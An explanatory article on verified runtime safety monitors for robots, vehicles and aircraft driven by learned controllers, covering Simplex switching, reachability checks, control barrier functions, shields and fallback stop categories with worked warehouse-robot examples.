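# Verified Safety Monitors and Dedicated Safety Processors for Physical AI Systems

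## What is a safety monitor, and why pair one with a learned controller?

A safety monitor is a small component that sits between a machine's controller and its motors. It checks the controller's commands or the machine's state, and can block, change or replace a command that could cause harm. Engineers have built safety monitors for reactors, aircraft and factory machinery for decades. They matter more now because robots, vehicles and drones increasingly run on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training. One example is a neural network that turns camera images into motion commands. Nobody can verify such a network in full, but engineers can make a monitor small enough to verify. This general approach, called runtime assurance, keeps a system safe by checking and correcting it while it runs, instead of proving the main controller safe beforehand.

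### The control loop and the warehouse robot

All these machines run a loop. Sensors (cameras, laser scanners, wheel encoders) measure the machine and its surroundings, and the controller computes a command from the measurements. Actuators such as motors and brakes carry out the command, the machine moves, and the sensors measure the result. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* gives the usual rate of real-time software as 10 to 100 cycles per second. At that rate, a bad command moves the machine within a fraction of a second, and if it causes a collision, later commands cannot undo it.

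"Physical AI" is the industry's term for machines that close this loop with artificial intelligence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive* applies it to humanoid robots, industrial arms, drones and increasingly autonomous vehicles. According to the article, safety has become pressing because industrial robots, which used to work inside large zones that kept people out, are starting to work right beside them.

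A wheeled robot might fetch boxes in a warehouse where people walk the same aisles. Its controller is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction ("bring the blue crate to bay four") and outputs motion commands. The controller drives well most of the time, but it is hard to know how often it doesn't.

### Why nobody can verify the controller in full

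Verifying a program means proving that it meets a specification for every input it could receive. The warehouse robot's network lacks such a specification because its input is an array of pixel values, while the rules that matter concern people, shelves and distances. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels contain a person, which is largely why a network is trained to recognize people. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) treats this mismatch between inputs and rules as the starting point for any assurance of such machines.

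Size is a separate obstacle. One colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, can take more than 10^360,000 different values, so a proof has to cover huge sets of inputs at once. Proof tools can do this for some small networks, but Zheng and colleagues report severe scaling problems with foundation models, the large general-purpose networks from which developers build vision-language-action models. A proof about a network also helps only if somebody can connect it to a requirement on the whole machine.

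Developers now keep improving controllers after deployment, using data collected from machines in service, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) describe in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*. A proof about one version of the network does not carry over to the next. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a controller that keeps learning while it operates cannot be verified in advance, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody yet knows how it will behave.

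### How far testing goes

The obvious alternative is to run the robot for a long time and count the accidents. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in N hours is e^(−λN). That chance is 5% when λN is about 3, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So after N hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

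The arithmetic is unkind to anyone who needs a very low rate.

| Failure rate to show (per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, day and night | 1,000 robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, also gives 30 million hours for the band of rates that begins at 10⁻⁷, in a table reprinted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022). Similarly, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) calculates that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate matches that of American human drivers, which would take 100 cars about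 12.5 years of nonstop driving.

According to Daniels and Tudor, these hours also count only if the software does not change during the test, the hardware stays the same, and the conditions of use match those of later service. A developer who retrains the warehouse robot's network every month has to start counting again each time, so even the fleet of 1,000 never gets past 730,000 hours, which supports a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

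Fixing faults as they appear does not close the gap either. Butler and Finelli used failure data from an experimental program to extrapolate how its failure rate would fall with each repair. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years of running the program. Later bugs take longer to find because they cause failures less often.

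Simulation can add evidence before a robot is built. Nvidia's Rev Lebaredian told Semiconductor Engineering that the company can test robots for "millions and millions of hours" before they get a physical body. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that once computing power makes long tests practical, the doubt shifts to the test equipment: whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones, and whether the program that passes or fails each run can be trusted. For example, thirty million simulated hours in a warehouse provide little evidence about how a robot will behave around crouching people if nobody in the simulation ever crouches behind a pallet.

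Engineers disagree about whether such statistics suit software. Daniels and Tudor think they do not, because software has memory and depends on its surroundings in ways that a constant failure rate does not capture. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without fault and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, accept probabilities for software. They find that an observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Neither side thinks that testing alone can establish very low failure rates for complex software. They disagree about what should replace it as the main evidence.

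### Controller, monitor and fallback

A safety monitor can avoid the problem by changing what has to be proved. The learned controller normally operates the machine, while the monitor checks the commands or the machine's state. When the monitor intervenes, control passes to a fallback controller, which is either a simple controller or a fixed action such as braking.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a small verified layer that stops it from adding, deleting or altering any item. When the fast program finishes, the layer checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program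 sorts the list. The result is right no matter what the fast program does, and Sha notes that a human could take the fast program's place without weakening the guarantee.

Nobody can check a robot's motion command for correctness the way they can check a list by running through it. The monitor therefore checks a weaker condition, which is whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the fallback controller could still keep it safe. Engineers call the set of such states the recoverable set. If the warehouse robot could drive on for another cycle and still brake before it reached the person ahead, the monitor lets the command through, however odd it looks. Otherwise, it applies the brakes. Rules for setting the boundary differ, but all of them let the controller's commands through inside the recoverable set without judging whether they are correct.

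Each obstacle to verifying the controller is therefore smaller for the monitor. A rule about distance, speed and braking is short enough to specify. A laser scanner that measures distances gives the monitor far fewer inputs to handle than a camera image would. Developers can also retrain the network without changing the monitor's code. The robot still needs the network to find the blue crate, but the monitor doesn't have to identify it.

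### Where the idea came from

The best-known version of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let factories and armed forces upgrade control software without shutting anything down, and their work did not involve neural networks. They describe a research department that found a better way to run a production process but could not get the plant to adopt it, because the last change to the control code had stopped the production line and the line manager wanted no more changes.

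The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority output. This guards against a broken computer but not against a mistake that every copy shares, and it creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new version and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex stops comparing outputs and instead lets new software control the plant as long as the plant stays within its safety constraints. A trusted safety unit handles all of the new software's communication with the outside, so that it can lock that software into a safe state.

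To demonstrate this, the team used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs. By the team's account, the changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse, though a pendulum is much simpler than a robot working among people. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, later applied the method to a chamber for depositing thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. The method extends naturally to learned controllers, since a retrained network is an upgrade that nobody has been able to check. Zheng and colleagues still use Simplex as the runtime layer of their 2026 proposal.

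Other industries arrived at similar designs independently. A nuclear plant has an emergency shutdown system that acts only when another system gets into a potentially unsafe condition, so Littlewood and Strigini measure it by its probability of failure on demand rather than by failures per hour. In aviation, Sha points to the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. The simplest example is the fenced robot cell in machine safety, which relied on the fence rather than the robot's program to keep people from harm. In hospitals, a patient who can press a button for more morphine acts as the controller that nobody can verify, and the pump has to stay safe whatever the patient does.

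### What a "verified" monitor does and does not establish

The phrase "verified safety monitor" invites people to run together three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the monitor's logic is correct. A mathematical proof can show that, given certain assumptions about sensors, brakes and timing, the monitor never lets the machine leave the recoverable set. This rules out some systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or code that every copy of the product shares. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs apply to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. Some guarantees cover even less. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex assume a verified fallback controller and a correct switching rule, which leaves out the hard part.

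Another claim is that the monitor's hardware is dependable, because even correct code can fail to protect people if the chip running it fails. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware faults, such as flipped memory bits, and keep it low with duplicate circuits, self-tests and often a safety processor. This processor is reserved for safety functions and isolated from the one that runs the learned controller. Certificates for such parts usually state a safety integrity level, a grade on the four-step scale of IEC 61508. The proof also depends on isolation, because Sha requires that faults in the complex software can neither corrupt the simple part nor delay it past its deadline.

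People near the robot care whether the whole machine is safe. That requires correct logic and dependable hardware, but also a scanner that detects the person and brakes that work as well as the model assumes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that Simplex may stop working correctly when a physical failure changes how the machine responds. Worn brake pads can do that even when the code is unchanged. The designers must also have anticipated the hazard. A monitor that only prevents collisions will not stop the arm from dropping a box on somebody's foot, even though its proof is valid.

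### Missed hazards and false alarms

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can miss a hazard, which means the controller does something unsafe and the monitor does not prevent the harm. For example, it might fail to brake the robot as it drives toward a person whose dark clothing reflects too little of the scanner's light. A monitor can also raise a false alarm, which means it intervenes when the controller is behaving safely. For example, it might stop the robot for a strip of plastic film drifting across the aisle.

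A more cautious monitor usually misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. Formal methods also err on the side of caution. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that tools for computing the recoverable set overestimate where the machine might go, so the set they can prove safe is smaller than the true one, and the monitor overrules harmless commands. A safety proof doesn't prevent this, since even a monitor that never allowed the robot to move would pass. But a robot that keeps stopping unnecessarily fetches few boxes, which gives its owners good reason to loosen the monitor's limits or switch it off.

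## How does a monitor decide when to overrule the controller?

The monitor should overrule the controller slightly before the last moment when the fallback controller can still prevent harm. For a robot that brakes in a straight line, high-school physics is enough to calculate that moment.

### The stopping distance

Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s, the monitor and brakes take 0.2 s to react, and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 m/s every second. The robot travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 m before it starts to slow. Braking then takes 1 s and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.0 m, so the robot stops after 1.2 s and 1.4 m.

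A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92 m in those 1.2 s. So the monitor has to act while the gap is still 1.4 + 1.92 = 3.32 m, plus a margin. For a robot speed v, a walking speed w, a reaction time τ and a braking rate a, the distance is

D = vτ + v²/(2a) + w(τ + v/a) + margin.

Slowing down near people helps a lot, because at 1 m/s the same robot needs only 1.57 m. At 2 m/s, every extra 0.1 s of delay adds 0.36 m. If worn brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², the required distance grows to 4.19 m, and a monitor still set to 3.32 m acts too late.

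Part of the margin covers the time between the monitor's checks. The gap closes at 3.6 m/s, so if the monitor checks 20 times a second, the gap shrinks by 0.18 m between checks. If the monitor measures 3.33 m and lets the command through, the next measurement is 3.15 m, and it is too late to stop in time. Unless the 0.2 s already includes the wait for the next check, the monitor has to act at 3.50 m.

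### Why a safe next state is not enough

A monitor needs to account for braking distance, because checking only that the next command does not cause a collision can let the system reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's current state breaks no rule because it has not hit anything, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

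The monitor therefore needs a set of states that the machine never has to leave. A set S is forward-invariant under a controller if a machine that starts in S stays in S for as long as that controller runs:

if x(t₀) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ t₀.

If S also contains no state that breaks the safety rule, a machine that starts in S stays safe.

The robot's brakes give a small example. Let d be its distance to a stationary pallet, d₀ the smallest distance the designers allow, and

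h = 4(d − d₀) − v².

If we ignore reaction time, the robot's braking distance is v²/4, so it can stop before d₀ exactly when h ≥ 0. Under full braking, d shrinks at rate v and v shrinks at rate 2, so h changes at the rate −4v + 4v = 0 and stays constant until the robot stops. A robot that starts braking with h ≥ 0 therefore keeps h ≥ 0, which means the set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward-invariant under braking.

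The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller. It is smaller if the brakes are weaker, and may be larger if the fallback can also swerve. The viability kernel is the largest set that any controller could keep invariant.

The monitor also has to consider what happens between checks. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires the monitor to overrule any command that could bring the machine into an unsafe state before the next check or leave it in an unrecoverable state at that check. There are four main ways to test for this, and many designs mix them.

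| Family | When the monitor intervenes | What engineers prepare in advance | Guarantee, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switching | The next state would lie outside the recoverable set | A verified fallback controller and its recoverable set | The machine stays in the recoverable set |
| Reachability check | Some state the machine could reach is unsafe or unrecoverable | A model with bounds on errors and disturbances, and a set of states known to be safe | Safety for every behaviour within the bounds |
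| Control barrier function | The command would use up the safety margin too fast | A function that measures the margin, and a proof that some available command always preserves it | The margin never falls below zero |
| Shield | The action could lead to a violation that the controller can no longer avoid | A finite model and the solution of a game played on it | No violation, or only a limited probability of one |

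### Switching at the edge of the recoverable set

A Simplex monitor uses a model of the machine to predict the state that the controller's next command would produce. If that state lies outside the recoverable set, the monitor switches to the fallback controller. This guarantees that the machine stays in the recoverable set, because it starts there, the monitor only allows commands that keep it there, and the fallback controller also keeps it there.

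The check itself takes little computation: for the braking robot, the monitor only has to evaluate h. Finding the set is harder, since few machines have a formula this simple. An arm with six joints has at least twelve state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Engineers often search for a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that decreases under the fallback controller, so the states with energy below c form an invariant set. Alternatively, they search for a barrier certificate, a function that is negative in unsafe states and that the fallback controller keeps from falling below zero. Hobbs and colleagues note that software can find both automatically when polynomials describe the machine's motion, though this requires a moderate to high amount of computation.

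In Barrier-based Simplex, Damare and colleagues derive the switching rule automatically from such a certificate. The monitor estimates the certificate's value one control period ahead using a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the certificate's current value and rates of change. It subtracts a bound on the estimate's error and switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less. The bound holds only within a known range of states, so the monitor also switches if the machine could leave that range during the period.

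The function h above can serve as the certificate. Suppose the robot is 1.0 m short of d₀ at 1.5 m/s, and the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² for the next 0.05 s.

- The current value is h = 4 × 1.0 − 1.5² = 1.75.
- Under this command h falls at a rate of 9 per second, so the estimate for the next check is 1.75 − 0.45 = 1.30.
- The error is at most 0.0075. The result is still well above zero and the command goes through.

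With 0.65 m left, the same speed and command give 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10, and the monitor brakes. The robot then needs 0.56 m to stop. h falls throughout the 0.05 s, so it is lowest at the end. If h could dip and recover within one period, the monitor would have to bound it over the whole period.

Damare and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that controls voltage in a microgrid, a small local power network. They report that the method kept the simulated grid safe even under deliberate attacks on the neural controller. Someone still has to find a certificate for each new machine. One of their two search methods works only for polynomial dynamics. The other trains a small neural network as a candidate certificate and checks it with an optimization program. This check is an additional verification problem, but a far smaller one than verifying the main controller.

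Near the boundary, the monitor may hand control to the fallback, detect that the machine is safe one cycle later, and hand control back, repeating this many times a second. Engineers call this chattering. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make the ride unpleasant. The usual remedy is hysteresis, where the controller regains control only once the machine is well inside the boundary. In Barrier-based Simplex, for example, the margin must be large enough to last several more periods at its current rate of change.

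### Predicting every state the machine could reach

The calculations so far used exact values for speed, distance and braking rate. A reachability check uses ranges instead. It computes a set that contains every state the machine could reach over the next interval, given the uncertainty in its current state and in how it responds. The monitor lets the command through only if every state in the set is acceptable.

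Suppose the robot's speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, its brakes deliver between 1.8 and 2.2 m/s², the measured gap is off by up to 5 cm, and the person walks at no more than 1.6 m/s. The monitor has to allow for the fastest robot with the weakest brakes, which needs 1.65 m and 1.37 s to stop. The person covers 2.19 m in that time. With the measurement error added, the monitor has to act when the gap is 3.88 m instead of 3.32 m. The extra half metre allows for every combination of these values, most of which will never occur.

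For machines with many interacting variables, no one combination is obviously the worst, so the software has to track a whole set of states through time. It approximates this set with simple shapes such as boxes or zonotopes, which are linearly transformed boxes. The true set soon bends into a shape that no box fits exactly, so the software has to enclose it in a larger one. The excess accumulates with every step, which researchers call the wrapping effect. More flexible shapes fit better but take longer to compute, which matters for a monitor that must finish within a few hundredths of a second.

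Predicting one interval ahead does not show whether the machine will stay safe afterwards. In one common solution, described by Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor simulates the fallback controller for a fixed time. It checks that the machine breaks no safety rule on the way and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already shown to be invariant. For a ground robot, standing still in a free spot is such a set. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers may use a safe circular flight path instead. This method needs no formula for the whole recoverable set, but longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

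In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues combine advance computation with checks at run time. They first compute a modest set of recoverable states by following the fallback controller from a few starting states until it reaches no new states. While the machine runs, the monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after following the controller's command for one control period. If that state is outside the set, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from it. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the new states to the set, so the monitor does not intervene there in the future.

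In a test on a simulated racing car whose fallback controller steers toward the middle of the track and stops, the first lap needed many new proofs, and after a few laps the number settled at around 40 per lap. On a desktop computer, the initial set of proofs took about 20 minutes, each new proof less than a second, and the ordinary check about 10 milliseconds. The ordinary check therefore fits into a fast control loop, but a new proof may not. The suggested solution for computers without power to spare is to use the fallback while the proof runs in the background.

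When the software tried to add larger regions around each new state, it needed 803 extensions instead of 2,945, but more of the proofs failed, so the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123. The car in the model could change speed instantly, but the warehouse robot's safety depends on how fast it can brake, so its model would need more variables and the computation would take longer.

### Changing the command as little as possible

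Monitors that use a control barrier function brake only as hard as the situation requires, which is often less than full force. If the robot is moving slightly too fast, they slow it slightly.

The designers choose a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, much like the certificate above. The monitor then limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross it.

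The simplest example is h = d − d₀, the distance left before the robot comes too close to a stationary pallet. When the robot drives toward the pallet at speed v, the distance shrinks at rate v, so ḣ = −v. The condition becomes

v ≤ γ(d − d₀).

With γ = 1 per second and d₀ = 0.5 m, the robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 2.5 m away, at 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away, and must stand still at 0.5 m. If the network commands 1.6 m/s at 1.5 m, the monitor reduces it to 1.0 m/s, but it does not change a command of 0.8 m/s.

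Most machines have several motors, so many commands can satisfy the barrier condition. In every cycle, the monitor solves a small optimization problem to find the one closest to the command the controller proposed. It minimizes ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the barrier condition, where u is the command the monitor issues and u_des is the controller's proposed command. If the motion depends linearly on the command, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) applies the method to car safety systems and to a robot that walks across stepping stones.

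The guarantee holds only if, in every state of the safe set, the motors can carry out some command that satisfies the condition. The one-line example does not ensure this, because it assumes the robot can change speed instantly. To stay on the limit v = γ(d − d₀), the robot has to decelerate at γv. At 2 m/s with γ = 1, that is 2 m/s², which is exactly what its brakes deliver. With γ = 4, the rule would still permit 2 m/s half a metre short of d₀. The robot needs one metre to stop from that speed, so it would cross the boundary at 1.4 m/s.

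A low γ avoids this but makes the robot slower than it needs to be. With γ = 1, a robot moving at 2 m/s has to start slowing 2 m short of d₀, though it could brake to a stop in 1 m. At 0.25 m from d₀, it may go no faster than 0.25 m/s, while the braking formula would permit 1 m/s. Könighofer and colleagues similarly describe straight-line barrier functions in general as easy to compute but overly conservative.

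If a person walks toward the robot at speed w, the condition becomes v ≤ γ(d − d₀) − w. At w = 1.6 m/s, the limit drops below zero once the person is within 2.1 m, so the robot has to back away. If a shelf is behind it, no command satisfies the condition and the optimization has no solution. The stopping-distance rule avoids this by requiring only that the robot has stopped by the time the two meet, so the person can still walk into it.

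Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) write in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that finding a good barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors is still an open problem. They add that if the machine's motion does not depend linearly on the command, the optimization becomes much harder, and guaranteeing that it finishes in time is difficult.

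Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a main drawback of barrier functions, since small fluctuations near the boundary can repeatedly switch the constraint on and off. Hobbs and colleagues instead count smoothness as an advantage, because the correction grows gradually as the machine approaches the boundary. Both can be right, because the correction varies smoothly in an exact model, but a real monitor works with noisy measurements at fixed intervals. How much it chatters probably depends more on the noise and the chosen function than on the type of method.

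### Blocking actions in a finite model

Shields come from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error and receives rewards for good results. The controller has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, which is dangerous on a real machine. A shield blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

To build a shield, engineers model the machine and its surroundings as a finite set of states and actions, and write the safety rule in a formal language. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses an action, the surroundings respond in any way the model permits, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The software works backwards from the losing states and marks every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding a loss. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

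For example, a robot moves along a row of squares toward a closed door. It moves 0, 1 or 2 squares per turn and can change its speed by at most one per turn. If it has two free squares ahead and a speed of 2, keeping that speed would bring it right in front of the door. On the next turn it could only slow to 1, so it would hit the door. The shield therefore blocks "keep speed 2" one turn before a collision is possible and still allows "slow to 1". As before, the shield keeps the robot within the recoverable set, and here the model is small enough to search completely.

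Unlike the other methods, a shield computed this way blocks an action only if, in the model, the controller could not stay safe after taking it. It can also enforce rules about the order and timing of events, such as "when the first signal rises, the second must rise within five steps". Könighofer and colleagues distinguish shields that offer the controller only safe actions from shields that replace an unsafe action after the controller has chosen it.

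The drawback is the large number of states to analyse. A floor of 100 by 100 squares with one robot, three speeds and one person has 300 million states, and a second person raises that to 3 trillion. Könighofer and colleagues describe a variant that analyses only the next few decisions while the system runs, but nobody can predict how long this will take. The variant therefore suits systems that can pause for an answer, but not a robot moving at 2 m/s.

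When the environment is partly random, a strict shield might have to block nearly every action. Probabilistic shields block an action only if it would leave the chance of staying safe below a threshold. They are more practical but give up the absolute guarantee of safety. Researchers have also built shields that look a limited number of steps ahead to enforce 43 safety rules across 31 Atari games. These produced the safest game-playing agents available in 2022. This result is weak evidence of how shields would perform in a warehouse, because an Atari game has few possible actions and its state is known exactly.

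### Checking a backup plan instead of verifying the fallback

Simplex switching relies on a fallback controller verified for every state in the recoverable set. Verification is easy for a robot that only has to brake, but much harder for an aircraft that has to avoid several others at once. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) drops this requirement. The fallback can be a neural network or any other unverified planner, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it.

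In every cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback planner extends it to a complete plan, which starts with that command and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
3. The monitor predicts the outcome of the plan and checks that it is permanently safe. This means that the machine breaks no safety rule while it carries out the plan, or afterwards if it repeats the last command forever.
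4. If the plan passes, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

For the warehouse robot, a plan could be "follow the network's command for 0.05 s, then brake to a standstill". If the planner crashes in the next cycle, the robot brakes, because that is the next step of the stored plan.

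The safety proof assumes that the machine starts with a permanently safe plan. The monitor only ever replaces that plan with another permanently safe one, and whatever remains of a safe plan after one step is also safe. So the machine always has a safe plan to follow, whatever the two controllers do. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, so Mehmood and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the learned controller keeps control throughout, provided that its commands are always recoverable, that the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and that the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners and monitors miss some safe plans, and each miss is a false alarm.

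The method still depends on the monitor's checking code and prediction model, and it needs a safe plan to start with. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that such a plan should be much easier to provide than a fallback controller that works from any state, but they concede that the method is a poor fit for systems in which the check often runs out of time.

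Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16 aircraft flying toward the middle of a circle. The fallback planner used neural networks from a two-aircraft collision-avoidance system, extended to larger groups. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the original system. With the monitor, set to a 1,500-foot minimum, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the closest approach was 5,342 feet without the monitor and 1,600 feet with it, so the monitor also caused smaller detours. Fifteen aircraft passed each other with a minimum distance of 1,500.5 feet.

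The half-foot margin in that last result offers limited reassurance, because it is possible only when aircraft behave exactly as the monitor predicts, as they do in the simulation. Computing time could also limit how far ahead the monitor can check. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If a computer simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in that time, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Longer plans would need faster code or more processors. The check is much faster for simple machines. For seven robots with simple linear motion, a laptop computed all reachable positions in about 2 milliseconds, including the effects of small random disturbances.

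### How much caution is enough?

All these methods can intervene too early, and people notice when they do. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the developers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system addressed this problem. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This sets an upper limit on the margin, and a design works only if a margin below that limit is long enough to cover delay and model error.

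Much current research tries to enlarge the recoverable set. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticize existing fallback controllers for guaranteeing safety only eventually, and only in a small region. They design fallback controllers for the largest possible invariant region and add a deadline for recovery. For instance, to shrink a deviation to 2% within 40 control steps, the Lyapunov function has to fall by roughly 18% at each step. They also limit the fallback's processor time and switch between versions that run at different rates. The method uses a linear approximation of the machine around its normal operating point, so it becomes less trustworthy as the machine moves away from that point, which is when the fallback is needed.

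Jäger and colleagues enlarge the recoverable set by taking into account the shape of the path ahead. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path, and how far it can drift and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends. A recoverable set valid for every bend is small, so they computed a separate set for each range of curvature in advance. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller. While the robot drives, the monitor combines only the sets for the bends just ahead. It can also choose between two fallback controllers, one that can recover from more states and one that recovers faster.

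In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, this worked as intended. The researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds, and in 1,000 runs of the standard two-fallback version the robot never strayed more than 0.97 m. The main controller also kept control for longer, up to a deviation of 0.71 m, rather than 0.60 m or 0.66 m with only one fallback. The monitor only needed to look one control period (0.05 s) ahead.

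Looking one period ahead failed badly on the real robot. The equations leave out wheel slip, the delay before the motors respond, and limits on acceleration.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation from the path on the real robot, across all set-ups |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

Every set-up stayed within the 1 m limit only at 0.75 s. At 0.5 s, each fallback controller kept the robot within the limit when used alone, but combining the two did not. The feature that gave the main controller more freedom in simulation had used up some of the margin that the real robot needed.

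The check was fast enough, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available. Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network drive the robot along an urban test track with a prediction time of 0.6 s. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 m, and the monitor stepped in about once per run. They had chosen the prediction time by trying several values on the robot, because the proof covers only the simplified equations. They propose to include slip, delay and acceleration limits in the advance computation next, so that the margin also follows from the proof.

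## What does the machine do after the monitor overrules the controller?

The machine carries out its fallback action, which limits how much protection the monitor can provide. Detecting a person in time doesn't help if every available response would hurt them. A poor fallback also shrinks the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe, so the monitor has to intervene constantly.

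### When standing still is safe

A fixed robot arm or a slow cart is nearly always safe standing still, so stopping works for almost every hazard. But an arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, and a box halfway onto a shelf may tip off if the arm stops. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers plan in advance how the robot will get out of such situations, then, at random points, withdraw its permission to act and compare its behaviour with the plan. The article is about withdrawn permission rather than detected hazards, but the same test would suit a safety monitor.

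Traffic may hit a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway, so the car has to change lanes and reach the hard shoulder before stopping. If that takes 30 seconds at 30 m/s, the fallback drives the car for up to 900 m, and it needs working sensors and steering the whole way. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. In both cases the fallback is itself a control system, which is much harder to verify than a brake.

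Legged robots have a different problem because they can fall over. A report on humanoid standards from the engineers' association IEEE (2025) suggests classifying robots by what keeps them upright. A robot stays stable when it is switched off if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by the points where it touches the ground, as on a four-wheeled cart. Balancing robots stay upright only through active control. Stepping robots also move their feet to change the area of support, and the most capable class can steady itself by gripping something like a handrail.

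### Three kinds of stop

The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Spring-loaded brakes clamp the wheels | The machine can no longer use its motors to brake, hold a load or balance |
| 1 | On until the machine has stopped, then off | A robot brakes smoothly and switches off | Motors and control software must work during the stop |
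| 2 | On during and after the stop | An arm holds a box in mid-air | A fault could start the machine moving again |

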